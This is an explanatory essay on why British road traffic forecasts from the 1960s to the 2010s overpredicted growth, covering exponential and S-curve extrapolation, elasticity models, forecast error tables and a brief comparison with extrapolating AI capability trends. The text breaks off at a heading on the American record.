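# What overpredicted road traffic forecasts teach about extrapolating AI trends

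## How trend forecasts work and how they are scored

A road traffic forecast estimates the total distance vehicles in a country will travel in a future year. Governments use these forecasts to plan roads and to judge how congestion and emissions will change. The usual unit is the vehicle mile, one vehicle travelling one mile, so the total depends on the number of vehicles and how far people drive them. The British government estimates actual traffic every year from about 8,000 manual roadside counts, about 300 automatic counters and data on road lengths. Forecasters call the measured result for a forecast year the outturn.

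British road traffic growth has slowed since the 1980s. According to the Department for Transport's *Road Traffic Estimates* (2016), traffic grew by 50% in the 1980s, 14% in the 1990s and 6% in the 2000s. The annual rate fell from roughly 4% to a little over 1%, then to about half a percent. Official forecasts nevertheless continued to show steep growth. The 1989 forecast, the earliest tabulated in Lyons and Marsden's *Opening out and closing down* (2019), predicted that traffic would grow by 83% to 142% between 1988 and 2025. The forecasters had the traffic counts but treated the slowdown as temporary. The methods available for forecasting anything that grows do much to explain why they did so for so long.

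### Continuing the trend and predicting the drivers

The simpler method is trend extrapolation: measure the past rate of growth and continue it. If the rate r stays constant, the quantity follows an exponential curve,

y = y0 e^(rt),

where y0 is the quantity today and t is the number of years from now. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, about 17 years at 4% a year and 2.3 years at 30%. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis an exponential is a straight line, so in practice forecasters often fit a straight line to the logarithms and extend it with a ruler or its software equivalent.

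The other method is to predict the quantity from its drivers, the things that cause it to change. Lyons and Marsden find that the British forecasts have relied mainly on three: population, income and the price of fuel. The forecaster starts from a recent base year and uses the expected path of each driver to work out traffic about 20 to 35 years ahead. Each driver is linked to traffic by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. VTPI's *Transportation Elasticities*, a reference work from a Canadian research institute, gives the example of an elasticity of −0.5 for vehicle use with respect to running costs, which means that a 1% rise in costs cuts vehicle use by 0.5%. *Road traffic demand elasticities* (Dunkerley, Rohr and Daly, 2015) reviews the published estimates for road traffic and reports values between −0.1 and −0.5 for fuel price and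 mostly between 0.5 and 1.4 for income.

Britain's National Transport Model, the computer model behind the official forecasts since the early 2000s, is more elaborate than a list of elasticities. It models four decisions: whether to make a trip, where to go, which mode to use and which route to take. It calculates the number of trips from population, jobs, households and car ownership, then divides them among destinations, modes and roads according to the time and money each option takes.

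An elasticity model partly explains traffic growth, because it can separate the effect of high petrol prices from the effect of a recession, which a line drawn through past traffic cannot do. But it still extrapolates. If income grows at a constant rate g and the income elasticity e never changes, traffic grows at e × g every year, which is again an exponential curve. The choice of e makes a large difference over a long period. If income grows by 2% a year, it rises by 81% in thirty years. Traffic then rises by 35% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by 130% with an elasticity of 1.4. Both elasticities lie within the range that Dunkerley and colleagues reported.

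Elasticities are estimated from past behaviour, which can change. Goodwin (2012), in *Peak Travel, Peak Car and the Future of Mobility*, collected signs that income was having less effect on car use. In British survey data, for instance, the richest fifth of men had cut their driving most, while the poorest fifth were still increasing theirs. Dunkerley and colleagues noted that much of the British evidence on car traffic was rather old. In *Factors which affect road traffic* (2015), published with their review, the Department for Transport concluded that there was no evidence for moving away from the elasticities already implied in its model. It called for an updated study, but the old elasticities stayed in use for lack of newer ones.

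The factors that drive traffic must also be forecast. To predict traffic in 2040, the model needs the population, income and fuel price of 2040, which come from other official projections. The Department for Transport's *Road Traffic Forecasts 2018* (2018) acknowledges that these projections are uncertain. Other assumptions extrapolate the past more directly. Four of the five sets of assumptions behind the 2015 forecasts held the number of trips per person constant, and the separate model for vans uses van traffic from the previous two years as one of its inputs.

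### Why a ceiling is hard to see early

Nothing in an exponential curve makes it stop. Car use plainly has some limit, and Goodwin recalls that the early traffic forecasters took this for granted: at some point everybody who wanted a car would have one. Transport researchers call the limit the saturation level; the plainer word is ceiling. The standard curve for growth towards a ceiling is the logistic curve,

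y = S/(1 + e^(-k(t - t0))),

where S is the ceiling, k is the growth rate at the very start and t0 is the moment at which the quantity reaches half its ceiling.

Its growth rate has a simple form. Write u for e^(-k(t - t0)), so that y = S/(1 + u). As time passes u shrinks at the rate k, that is, du/dt = -ku. Differentiating y gives

dy/dt = kSu/(1 + u)^2,

and dividing by y leaves ku/(1 + u). Since y/S = 1/(1 + u), the fraction u/(1 + u) equals 1 - y/S. Hence

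growth rate = k(1 - y/S).

Growth begins at nearly k, has fallen to half of k when the quantity is halfway up, and reaches zero at the ceiling.

Now take k = 30% a year and a quantity that stands at 5% of its ceiling. It grows at 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5% a year. If the ceiling were ten times higher, the same quantity would stand at 0.5% of it and would grow at 29.85%. The gap is 1.35 percentage points. An error of just 1% in each annual measurement puts an error of about 1.4 points into the growth rate between one year and the next, enough to swamp it. Nor does the forecaster know k beforehand, so growth of 28.5% could just as well be an exponential with a slightly lower rate and no ceiling at all. The futures are very different, though. With the quantity starting at 5:

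| Years from now | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 19 | 22 | 22 |
| 10 | 51 | 92 | 100 |
| 15 | 83 | 311 | 450 |
| 20 | 96 | 670 | 2,017 |

The low ceiling shows in the falling growth rate. After five years, the quantity with the ceiling of 100 grows at 24% a year, and the one with the ceiling of 1,000 at 29%. The difference is visible, but a recession or a shortage could also cause it.

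Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) that early data on an S-shaped curve carry much information about the growth rate and almost none about the ceiling, and that this reverses past the midpoint. If the curves in a family are purely exponential until they reach half their ceiling, even unlimited perfect measurements before that point carry no information about the ceiling. They also simulated a logistic curve with a true ceiling of 1, estimating the ceiling from five noisy points before the midpoint in each of 500 trials. The estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when the estimator knew the true growth rate. These averages make the method look more reliable than it was, since any single trial was far less certain and the procedure ruled out ceilings above 2 from the start. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*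 (2021) contains a similar test, in which data from the early and middle parts of a logistic curve left an extremely wide range of possible ceilings.

Fitted S-curves also tend to underestimate the ceiling. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, fitting programs make an S-curve level off as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make the bias worse. Sandberg and colleagues observe that fitted midpoints tend to land close to the present and fitted ceilings near twice the current level, and they advise treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound. For example, the biologist Raymond Pearl fitted a logistic curve to the American censuses from 1790 to 1910 and got a maximum population of 197 million, according to *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022). The United States passed that figure in the 1960s.

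A ceiling fitted to British traffic in 2010 would have done no better. Under the formula above, growth plotted against the level of traffic should form a straight line. A line through the figures for the three decades reaches zero growth at about 1.8 times the 1980 level, almost exactly where traffic stood in 2010. The Department for Transport's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain* puts traffic in 2025 at 342.6 billion vehicle miles, more than a tenth above that limit. Forecasters therefore risk aiming far too high if they leave out the ceiling, and too low if they estimate it from a recent slowdown.

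### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts are usually scored by their error, which is the forecast minus the actual value, divided by the actual value. A positive error means the forecast was too high. In 2015, for example, the Department for Transport published five scenarios, each a forecast of what would happen if stated assumptions came true. The scenario furthest from the actual 2017 figure had an error of +6.8%.

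Errors of this kind look small because most of the traffic was already there. If a forecaster expects traffic to grow by 20% and it grows by 10%, the forecast error is only +9% (10 divided by 110), even though the forecaster expected twice the actual growth. The error in growth may matter more to anyone deciding whether to widen a road.

A fair score also starts from the year a forecast was published. The scenarios published in 2015 used 2003 as their base year and included figures for 2010. Getting the 2010 figures right was a useful check on the model, but it didn't test the model's ability to predict the future because 2010 had already passed.

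A forecast has to be scored as first published. A department that issues new forecasts every few years always has a recent one, which is usually close to the latest observed figure because it has had little time to go wrong. *Grow, peak or plateau* (Lyons and Goodwin, 2014) reports that official British forecasts of car travel since about 1989 had come down with each revision. The later figures were more useful to later planners, but they did not correct the case for any road already justified with the 1989 figures. Scoring only the newest forecast would leave the error in the 1989 forecast out of the record.

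Complete tests are rare because few people keep a forecast for forty years. Goodwin found a complete test in a British forecast from 1974 that ran to 2010, and he judged it remarkably accurate. He added that errors can offset each other, so an accurate forecast for the final year does not prove that the method was sound.

### The chart of successive forecasts

One kind of chart compares past traffic forecasts with actual traffic, with the year on the horizontal axis and the amount of traffic on the vertical axis. One line, usually black, shows actual traffic, and each of the others shows a forecast from a different year, as originally published. In the best-known American example, the black line flattens and then dips after 2007, while one coloured forecast line after another climbs away from it. When the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed this chart in *What do Paul Samuelson and the U.S.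 Department of Transportation have in common?*, a reader who had worked for an electricity company recalled similar charts, which his colleagues called fan graphs, from the years after the first oil embargo.

On such a chart, the forecast error in any year after publication is the vertical distance between the coloured line and the black line, divided by the height of the black line. If the forecasters are learning from a slowdown, each new coloured line rises less steeply than the last. If the lines are parallel, the forecasters have corrected the starting level each time but kept the old growth rate. Gelman complained that the American lines stayed close to parallel for more than a decade. He thought that straight-line extrapolation was reasonable in many settings, but that repeating it after the data had contradicted it was inexcusable.

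There are British charts of the same kind. *Due diligence, traffic forecasts and pensions* (Goodwin, 2012) came with one that Mitchell, Stokes and Goodwin calculated from official sources. The article opened with the chair of the Transport Planning Society calling the forecasts "now so far from reality" that they needed an urgent review. In 2018 the Department for Transport drew its own chart, with four forecasts published between 2009 and 2015. All four started from 2003, so a forecast could already differ from actual traffic when it was published.

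The chart cannot show why the forecasts missed. Another of Gelman's readers objected that miles driven had tracked national income for decades, so the traffic model might have been adequate and the economic forecasts that planners put into it wrong. The number of lines can also mislead, because ten forecasts that all overshoot the same flat decade are closer to one mistake than to ten. The black line ends when the chart is drawn, and later data can change how the forecasts look. In 2020 a reader returned to Gelman's post with newer American figures and concluded that those who had expected growth were right.

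### The same question about AI

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) also continue a measured trend. A prominent example uses a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, plots time horizons against the models' release dates, and the points lie close to an exponential curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) says the plot has convinced many people that AI as a whole is advancing exponentially and, presumably, that it will bring investors returns. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a simple extrapolation from the time horizons of ten GPT models at a stricter 80% success rate, fitting a straight line to their logarithms and extending it to the end of 2030.

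*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits METR's data with S-curves instead of an exponential. Its main model, a product of two S-curves, gives nearly the same forecast as the exponential until about July 2026, then flattens while the exponential keeps climbing. The paper presents this model as a plausible alternative and argues that the data alone cannot rule out either. A simpler fit, with a single S-curve, put the midpoint in June 2025, five months before the newest model in the data. Sandberg and colleagues would expect an S-curve fitted too early to have a midpoint close to the present, whether or not a ceiling is near.

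## Up to 1989: British forecasts drop their ceiling and then come in too low

British traffic forecasters began with S-curves. In the fifteen years after the war, official forecasts tended to underestimate both the growth of car ownership and its ceiling. Allanson's *Car Ownership Forecasting* attributes part of the error to leaving out hire purchase, which let households pay for a car in instalments. J. C. Tanner of the Road Research Laboratory, a government research station, published his approach to the problem in 1962. Like others, he continued past trends, but his trend bent towards a ceiling for the number of cars per person. *Increase in the numbers of vehicles*, a chapter of the 1963 government report *Traffic in Towns*, defends continuing past trends on the ground that so much was unknown that forecasters could only project the past and look at the United States.

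### A ceiling read off the counties

Tanner needed a ceiling before he could draw the curve, but car ownership was still too early on the curve for him to estimate one from past national figures. The laboratory therefore used differences between counties. According to Button and Pearman's *The theory and practice of car ownership forecasting*, it plotted annual growth in car ownership against the current level of ownership across counties, fitted a straight line, and took the level at which the line reached zero growth as the ceiling.

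The straight line follows from the logistic growth rate, k(1 - y/S), where y is now car ownership. If every county follows the same curve and some are further along it, the counties with the most cars per person show where the others are heading. As an invented example, suppose car ownership grows 6% a year in counties with 200 cars per 1,000 people and 3% a year in counties with 300. The growth rate falls 3 percentage points for every extra 100 cars, so the line reaches zero at 400.

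The forecaster then enters this ceiling into the curve, along with the country's current car ownership and growth rate. If ownership is 200 cars per 1,000 people and growing at 5% a year, it is halfway to a ceiling of 400, so k must be 10%. Ownership reaches 292 after ten years and 352 after twenty. Steady growth of 5% would have taken it to 544 after twenty years.

Button and Pearman point out that the method was convenient because its curve depended only on time, so forecasters could avoid predicting incomes. According to Goodwin, however, the forecasters thought that income, and to a smaller degree prices, affected how fast the country approached its ceiling.

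But Button and Pearman report that the estimated ceiling depended heavily on which year's county figures went into the calculation, and that it tended to rise as later years came in. The invented example suggests how. If a good year adds one percentage point to growth everywhere, the two groups of counties grow at 7% and 4%, and the line reaches zero at 433 instead of 400. Critics also accused the laboratory of selecting its data and objected to its type of regression. The laboratory later adopted a looser estimate, which drew on the likely number of drivers and on trends abroad, but Button and Pearman still found no theory in it to explain why ownership should stop at that level.

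### Tulpule's forecast and its rivals

A. H. Tulpule used Tanner's method to forecast car ownership and traffic up to 2010. Goodwin, who dates the forecast to 1974 in his text and 1973 in his bibliography, was impressed by its accuracy over nearly forty years. Forecasters at the time did not think it unlikely that car ownership would reach a ceiling of around 400 cars per 1,000 people in the first decade of the 21st century, which their successors considered highly improbable. Yet officials abandoned the method as inaccurate within ten years.

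They had grounds for doing so. A parliamentary answer in Hansard (1977), the official record of Parliament, compares the laboratory's forecasts with the actual figures, and every forecast for 1975 was too high. The 1972 forecast, apparently Tulpule's, was 160 billion vehicle miles for 1975, 7% above the actual 150 billion after only three years. The 1973 oil crisis explains some of this, since traffic fell by nearly 2% in 1974, but not all of it, because the laboratory's 1965 forecast of car numbers was already 18% too high in 1970.

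The record looks different over a longer period. A later answer, in Hansard (1993), lists six official forecasts for all motor traffic except two-wheelers, with actual traffic up to 1992. From these figures, the errors in the first five forecasts are as follows.

| Base year of forecast | Error in 1980 | Error in 1985 | Error in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | +20% | +18% | −4% |
| 1971 | +11% | +8% | −10% |
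| 1975 | +1% to +11% | 0% to +13% | −17% to −6% |
| 1978 | no figure | −11% to −2% | −29% to −18% |
| 1982 | no figure | −4% to 0% | −23% to −14% |

The forecast with the 1971 base appears to be Tulpule's. It was well above the outturn around the time officials gave up the method, and well below it ten years later. This gives some numerical support to Goodwin's caution about offsetting errors. The 1968 forecast is an even clearer example, since it was 20% too high in 1980 but exactly matched the provisional outturn for 1992.

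Luck probably doesn't fully explain why Tulpule's forecast was accurate for 2010. Goodwin notes that an S-curve far below its ceiling can be quite sensitive to income and prices, so mistakes about them can cause large errors. Near the ceiling, the ceiling itself limits the error. A forecaster with roughly the right ceiling can therefore miss badly in the middle of the period and recover by the end. It is hard to judge how much credit Tanner's method deserves, because the laboratory revised its forecasts every few years, its estimate of the ceiling shifted with the data, and Goodwin's long test covers only one of the forecasts.

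Meanwhile, every revision from 1968 to 1978 lowered the forecasts for 1990, as the slow growth of the 1970s entered the data, and they ended up too low. By the 1980s forecasters also used different factors. Peter Bottomley, a transport minister, said in Hansard (1988) that the forecasts were based on how traffic related to national income, fuel prices and changes in people's behaviour over time. He did not list a ceiling among these factors. The department made a high and a low forecast because it was unsure about income and fuel prices.

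### Five years of underprediction

In March 1985 the Department of Transport, forerunner of today's Department for Transport, issued the 1982-based forecasts in the table above. Four years later an MP asked how accurate they had been. Bottomley's reply of 17 April 1989, in Hansard (1989), gives each year's traffic growth in percent; the last row compounds the five years.

| Year | Outturn | Low forecast | High forecast |
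|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 1985 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 1986 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 1987 | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| All five years | 27.0 | 8.6 | 16.5 |

Only 1985 fell inside the range. Bottomley added that the forecasts concerned long-term growth and that nobody should expect them to be accurate for single years. That is a fair defence of a miss in any one year, but the misses did not cancel out. By 1988 even the high forecast had a forecast error of −8%, and it had allowed for only about three-fifths of the growth. The Department of Transport's *Road Traffic in Great Britain* (1989) re-estimated past traffic by a new method and still found growth of 28% over the same five years, excluding motorcycles as the forecasts did, so the boom was not an accident of measurement.

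Ministers were slow to admit the problem. In June 1986 an MP complained that the forecasts for the M25, London's orbital motorway, had grossly underestimated its traffic. Bottomley answered that he was generally satisfied with the department's methods and record (Hansard, 1986). In February 1988 he told the Commons that growth had been at the upper end of the forecast range (Hansard, 1988). That was true in 1985, when traffic was exactly at the top of the range, but growth of 6.1% in 1986 had pushed it above the range.

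The error was hard to miss on the M25. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, named 40 sections of road where traffic was far higher than forecast. On one section of the M25 it was 161% higher. Sixteen stretches of the motorway carried more than the 79,000 vehicles a day they were designed for. In January 1989 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee questioned Sir Alan Bailey, the department's most senior civil servant, about the findings. According to *M25* (1989), a report in the road haulage magazine *Commercial Motor*, he admitted serious mistakes and blamed inaccurate economic forecasts. The list includes only roads that exceeded their forecasts, so it can't show how the average road did, but the national forecasts were also too low.

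The following year, the Commons transport committee largely accepted Bailey's explanation. In its report, quoted in Commercial Motor (1990), the committee wrote that the M25 forecasts dated from the mid-1970s, when high oil prices and low growth shaped forecasters' thinking, and that the Treasury had then failed to predict the extent of the boom. The magazine called this nonsense and asked whether nobody at the department had disagreed with the Treasury. The committee also recommended a forecasting method that took account of the consequences of being wrong. That advice applied to forecasts that were too high as well as too low, though in 1990 the visible problem was a motorway with too few lanes.

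### The forecast of May 1989

When Bottomley replied, the department was still using the 1985 forecasts. They implied that traffic would grow by 1.2% to 2.5% in 1989 and by 10% to 22.5% over the eleven years to 1999. Traffic had grown by 5.2% in 1988, and at that rate it would have reached the top of the eleven-year range in about four years.

A month later, on 18 May 1989, the Secretary of State for Transport, Paul Channon, announced new forecasts. He said that economic growth had raised the demand for transport to levels "well above all forecasts", so the department had reviewed traffic trends and now projected substantially faster growth (Hansard, 1989). The new range was traffic growth of 83% to 142% by 2025, and the long run of overprediction starts with it.

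The forecasters expected growth to slow from its boom rate. Growth of 83% to 142% over the 37 years from 1988 is about 1.7% to 2.4% a year, and even the higher rate is less than half that of 1988. The boom had more influence on the forecasts for the early years. In the 1993 table, the new forecast implies growth of 5% to 9% between 1988 and 1990, compared with 2% to 5% in the old one. Up to 1992 the new range works out at 2.4% to 4% a year, with slower growth afterwards.

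The range from 83% to 142% came from differing assumptions about economic growth and fuel prices, as the minister Robert Key explained in Hansard (1994). Small differences in these assumptions can produce a range this wide, because its two ends differ by less than 0.8 percentage points of traffic growth a year. The forecasts also varied widely by type of vehicle. In July, Commercial Motor (1989) reported that the department projected growth of 215% for vans, up to 141% for heavy lorries and none for buses.

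To appraise a road scheme, the department multiplied the traffic count on that stretch by a growth factor based on these national percentages and adjusted for local conditions. A forecast that was too high would therefore exaggerate future traffic on many roads at once, even where the department had counted present traffic correctly.

Channon presented the forecasts together with a white paper, *Roads for Prosperity*. He said that in light of the new figures, the government had concluded that it must widen existing roads and build new ones, and that the programme needed a "step change", growing from over £5 billion to over £12 billion. The government was also under pressure from industry groups, which had lobbied intensely beforehand, as Melia notes in *Why Did UK Governments Cut Road Building in the 1990s*. John Prescott, who spoke for the Labour opposition, accepted the need for more roads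 but argued that if traffic really grew by 83% to 142%, no government could keep expanding the network to match it, even if that were desirable.

The Public Accounts Committee published its report on road planning on the same day. Robert Sheldon, for the committee, told Channon that it showed some of the department's planning methods were inadequate, and asked whether the new proposals took this into account. Channon replied that they dealt with some of the difficulties "by chance rather than by design". When the committee's criticism continued into July, the department answered that much of it concerned old forecasts and that most of the recent ones had been reasonably accurate. By then, the 1985 forecast had been wrong for four of its five years.

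In September the department also rebased its traffic statistics, revising past figures and so changing the level against which forecasts are scored. It had found an error in an earlier revision of the 1973 traffic census, and larger samples showed that it had been undercounting traffic on minor roads. The correction raised the estimates of past traffic by about 10% and left the growth rates almost unchanged. Because the forecast consisted of growth rates, the predicted total for 2025 also rose, from 370–490 billion vehicle miles to 407–538 billion. Actual traffic that year was 342.6 billion vehicle miles.

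The department lowered its forecasts after the slow 1970s, and a boom followed. It raised them in 1989, after five years of the boom, and growth slowed almost at once. Early in 1990, shortly before a recession began, the government published a detailed version of the road programme. Provisional figures showed traffic in 1992 at 8% above its 1988 level, compared with 10% in even the low forecast. In November 1993 Key told the Commons that the 1989 forecasts remained the government's "best view" of future traffic (Hansard, 1993).

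## 1989 to 2014: forecasts stay too high in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands

British ministers and officials used the 1989 forecast for eight years. In February 1994 Key restated it as growth of 58% to 94% between 1994 and 2025 (Hansard). Two years later the department published "stress maps" of congestion based on the forecast's high and low projections (Hansard, 1996). The projections were for car traffic to grow by 1.7% to 2.6% a year between 1995 and 2005, while all traffic grew by about 1.4% a year in the 1990s. The forecast may have been easier to believe because motorway traffic had grown by 6.4% a year between 1985 and 1995, compared with 2.9% on other roads.

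A new forecast replaced it in 1997, and several more followed. The main ones were:

| Forecast | Area | Period | Central growth | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Great Britain | 1988–2025 | none | 83% to 142% |
| 1997 | Great Britain | 1996–2031 | 60% | 12% to 19% for 2001–2010 |
| 2008 | England | 2003–2025 | 32% | 22% to 40% |
| 2011 | England | 2010–2035 | 44% | 34% to 55% |
| 2013 | England | 2010–2040 | 43% | 27% to 57% for main roads, 2013–2040 |

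The central figure for 1997 comes from Hansard (1998), and the range from yearly low and high figures in Hansard (2002). *DfT rejects peak car hypothesis and predicts return to traffic growth* (Forster, 2012) gives the 2011 forecast, and *The DfT rejects theory of ‘peak car’* (ORourke, 2013) gives the 2013 figure. The main-road range comes from Local Transport Today's *Road traffic forecasts* (2014). The 1989 forecast had no central figure. Robert Atkins, a transport minister, told the Commons that the high and low forecasts were equally possible (Hansard, 1990).

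The forecasts cover different periods, so their percentages are easier to compare as yearly rates. The 1989 range was 1.7% to 2.4% a year, and the four later central forecasts were 1.4%, 1.3%, 1.5% and 1.2%. So the department stopped projecting the growth of the 1980s. Its new rates were close to actual traffic growth in the 1990s and early 2000s, about 1.4% a year, and it kept to them when traffic stopped growing after 2007.

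### How the National Transport Model works

The forecasts from 2008 to 2013 came from the National Transport Model. The Department for Transport's *Road Transport Forecasts 2008* (2008) describes the model's parts in order.

The model first estimates the number of trips. One component estimates car ownership from income, driving licences and the price of cars. Another divides the country into zones and estimates how many trips start and end in each, with homes producing trips and workplaces, schools and shops attracting them. The cost of travel barely affects the total, a choice the department justified with its National Travel Survey. Population, income and jobs therefore mostly determine how often people travel, before roads enter the calculation.

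A demand model then decides where the trips go and how people make them, choosing among driving, riding as a passenger, rail, bus, cycling and walking. It compares the options by generalised cost, which combines the time and money a journey takes. In practice the model converts the money into minutes:

generalised time = journey time + money cost / value of time.

If a traveller values time at 20p a minute, a 25-minute drive that costs £2.40 counts as 37 minutes, and a 40-minute train journey that costs £3 counts as 55. The drive is the better option by 18 minutes. Not every traveller in the model switches to the better option, because the department fitted the model's responses to what different kinds of people did in the survey.

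The last step puts the car trips on the roads. A component called FORGE takes the traffic counted on each stretch of road and scales it up using elasticities from the demand model. For each type of road, a curve links speed to the amount of traffic. If the added cars slow the road, the longer driving time goes back into the demand model. In the example, a delay of 8 minutes cuts the car's advantage from 18 minutes to 10. Some people then go by train, choose a nearer destination, drive at another time or take another road. According to the department, switching mode is usually a small part of this response.

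A freight model projects lorry traffic for 15 kinds of commodity, and a separate, much simpler equation projects van traffic from national income and the price of fuel.

Congestion therefore restrains traffic in the model, but in the 2008 forecast it came nowhere near stopping traffic growth. The department forecast that time lost to congestion would rise by 37% per kilometre by 2025, which would add only about four seconds to the average kilometre. It still expected traffic to grow by 30% in urban areas and 35% in rural ones.

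The forecast growth in traffic came from assumptions about factors such as population and the economy. *National Transport Model 2008 Forecasts*, a set of slides by Jay, a member of the modelling team, lists a population increase of 14.5% between 2003 and 2025 and long-term economic growth of about 2.5% a year. The forecast of 32% more traffic works out to about 15% more per person. Assuming strong economic growth and cheap oil raised the forecast to 40%. Assuming weak growth and expensive oil lowered it to 25%, and adding low migration lowered it to 22%.

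The department also tested a recession in which national income fell by 3.5% over two years, as in the early 1980s. It assumed that the economy would return to its trend rate of growth after 2010, so the test covered how deep the interruption might be but not whether growth would recover.

### Scoring the British forecasts

The 1989 and 2008 forecasts both covered 2025. The Department for Transport's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain, 2025* (2026) gives estimated traffic for that year as 342.6 billion vehicle miles in Great Britain and 292.6 billion in England.

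The 2011 forecast makes a good worked example because Forster reported it in vehicle miles. Traffic in England would rise from 261.2 billion in 2010 to 375.6 billion in 2035. That is a factor of 1.438 in 25 years, or 1.46% a year. After fifteen years of steady growth, traffic would stand at

261.2 × 1.0146^15 ≈ 325 billion.

The forecast error is then (325 − 292.6)/292.6, or +11%. The low case, which rose to 349.8 billion in 2035, gives 311 billion and an error of +6%.

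Steady growth was only an assumption, and the department had published forecasts for the years in between. The Department for Transport's *Road traffic (vehicle kilometres) by vehicle type and road class* (2012), part of a statistical yearbook, sets traffic in 2003 at 100 and gives forecasts of 101 for 2010, 106 for 2015, 117 for 2020 and 129 for 2025. The forecast for 2025 is therefore 261.2 × 129/101, or 334 billion, and the error rises to +14%. Assuming steady growth made the error look smaller because the department expected most of the growth between 2015 and 2025, at 2% a year.

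The same index puts English traffic in 2003 at about 259 billion, the base level for scoring the 2008 forecast. The 1989 forecast is the rebased one, 407 to 538 billion. Working back through later growth figures gives a base level of about 276 billion for 1997. The table also includes a score for each forecast in 2019, the last year before the pandemic, assuming steady growth between published years.

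| Forecast | Case | Forecast for 2025, billion vehicle miles | Error in 2025 | Error in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989, Great Britain | low | 407 | +19% | +9% |
| | high | 538 | +57% | +38% |
| 1997, Great Britain | central | 416 | +21% | +16% |
| 2008, England | lowest | 316 | +8% | +3% |
| | central | 341 | +17% | +10% |
| | high | 362 | +24% | +14% |
| 2011, England | low | 311 | +6% | 0% |
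| | central | 334 | +14% | +3% |
| | high | 340 | +16% | +6% |
| 2013, England | central | 312 | +7% | 0% |

Every case was too high in 2025, including the lowest one the department modelled in 2008. The errors shrink down the table partly because later forecasts had fewer years in which to go wrong. They are also a good deal smaller when measured in 2019, since English traffic in 2025 was only 1.1% above its 2019 level, whereas the central forecast of 2011 implied growth of 12% in those six years. The forecasters could hardly have allowed for a pandemic, and traffic had been growing again before it, so the 2019 column is the fairer test of the 2011 and 2013 forecasts. Using 2019 reduces the errors of the older forecasts much less.

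The Department for Transport has revised the past traffic figures on which these errors depend. Its *Transport Statistics Great Britain* (2011) put traffic in 2010 at 308.1 billion vehicle miles, but by June 2013 the figure in its *Road Traffic Statistics 2012* (2013) was 303.2 billion. That 1.6% revision is more than half the size of the central 2011 forecast's error for 2019. The uncertainty is larger for the 1989 forecast. Working back from 308.1 billion using each decade's growth gives about 235 billion for 1988, compared with the 222 billion implied by the rebased forecast. On the higher base, the low case was 26% too high in 2025. Either way, traffic grew by about half in 37 years, while the department's low case forecast growth of 83%.

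The 1997 forecast was more accurate at first than its error in 2025 suggests. In 2002 the department applied its low and high growth rates to the 2001 traffic level. With 1997 traffic set at 100, this gave 113.4 to 117.9 for 2007 and 117.6 to 124.5 for 2010. The traffic figures published in 2011 imply about 114 for 2007, just inside the range, and 110 for 2010. The low case was roughly right for six years, but by 2010, after three years of falling traffic, it was 7% too high. A check in 2007 would have found little wrong, except that traffic was at the bottom of the range despite years of steady economic growth.

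Checks of this kind reassured the department, which wrote in 2008 that the forecasts "continue to closely match observed data". It had compared traffic since 2003 with its model's path from 2003 to 2010, using up-to-date inputs. But traffic had grown by only 4.6% by 2007, so an error would have been hard to see. The new forecast for 2010, revised for the recession, was 4% above the 2003 level. Actual traffic was about 1% above it, so the forecast was already about 3% too high after two years.

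### The growth moves into the future

Comparing the 2008 and 2011 forecasts year by year shows how the department treated the slowdown. Both start from 2003 = 100.

| Year | 2008 forecast | 2011 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 104 | 101 |
| 2015 | 117 | 106 |
| 2025 | 132 | 129 |

In its 2011 forecast, the department cut its figure for 2015 by 11 points but its figure for 2025 by only 3. It now expected traffic to grow by 22% between those years, up from 13% in the 2008 forecast, which would bring traffic almost back to the 2025 level forecast in 2008. According to the 2011 yearbook, traffic had fallen for three years running, for the first time since records began in 1949, but the forecasts suggested that "the longer term trend of continual traffic growth will resume". The department regarded the fall as a temporary blip, according to Forster's article.

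It was a defensible reading of three years that included a severe recession, but traffic growth had slowed well before then. In the department's own table, growth fell from 8.4% a year in the 1950s to 1.4% in the 1990s and stayed at that rate from 2000 to 2007. In 2008 the department noted that the rate had generally been declining and expected this to continue "to some extent".

The 2011 forecast's error also varied widely by vehicle type. The forecast growth here is for England and the actual growth is for Great Britain, based on figures published in 2011 and 2026, so small differences between them mean little.

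| Vehicle | Forecast growth, 2010–2025 | Actual growth, 2010–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 24% | 8% |
| Vans | 51% | 41% |
| Lorries | 28% | −1% |

Cars account for most of the total error because they make up about three-quarters of all traffic. The van forecast, which used a simple equation, came closest, and the lorry forecast, which used a freight model covering 15 commodities, had the largest proportional error. One period isn't enough to show that simple methods are better, and van traffic may have grown for reasons that the equation left out. But the forecasts for cars and lorries had large errors despite their more detailed models.

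The problem was worse in London. In 1999 ministers estimated from the 1997 forecast that London's traffic would grow by about 30% in thirty years. In 2008 the department forecast 30% growth between 2003 and 2025, although it admitted that London's traffic had been growing more slowly than forecast and promised a review. According to TransportXtra's *The National Transport Model (NTM)* (2012), the latest central forecast was higher still, at 43% between 2010 and 2035, even though traffic had been falling for more than a decade.

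Transport for London forecast 10% growth between 2007 and 2031. Its figure assumed extra spending on public transport, walking and cycling, so the two forecasts were not quite comparable. Still, Keith Buchan, who chaired the Transport Planning Society and whose call for an urgent review Goodwin had quoted, thought the 43% was "implausible". Buchan blamed the persistence of the growth on the modellers' assumption that car ownership would eventually reach a fixed ceiling. Whenever growth fell behind, the model restored it later. Tanner had used a ceiling to slow his forecasts down, but in Buchan's account a ceiling that was still far off had the opposite effect, because the forecast always had to reach it.

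### The American record

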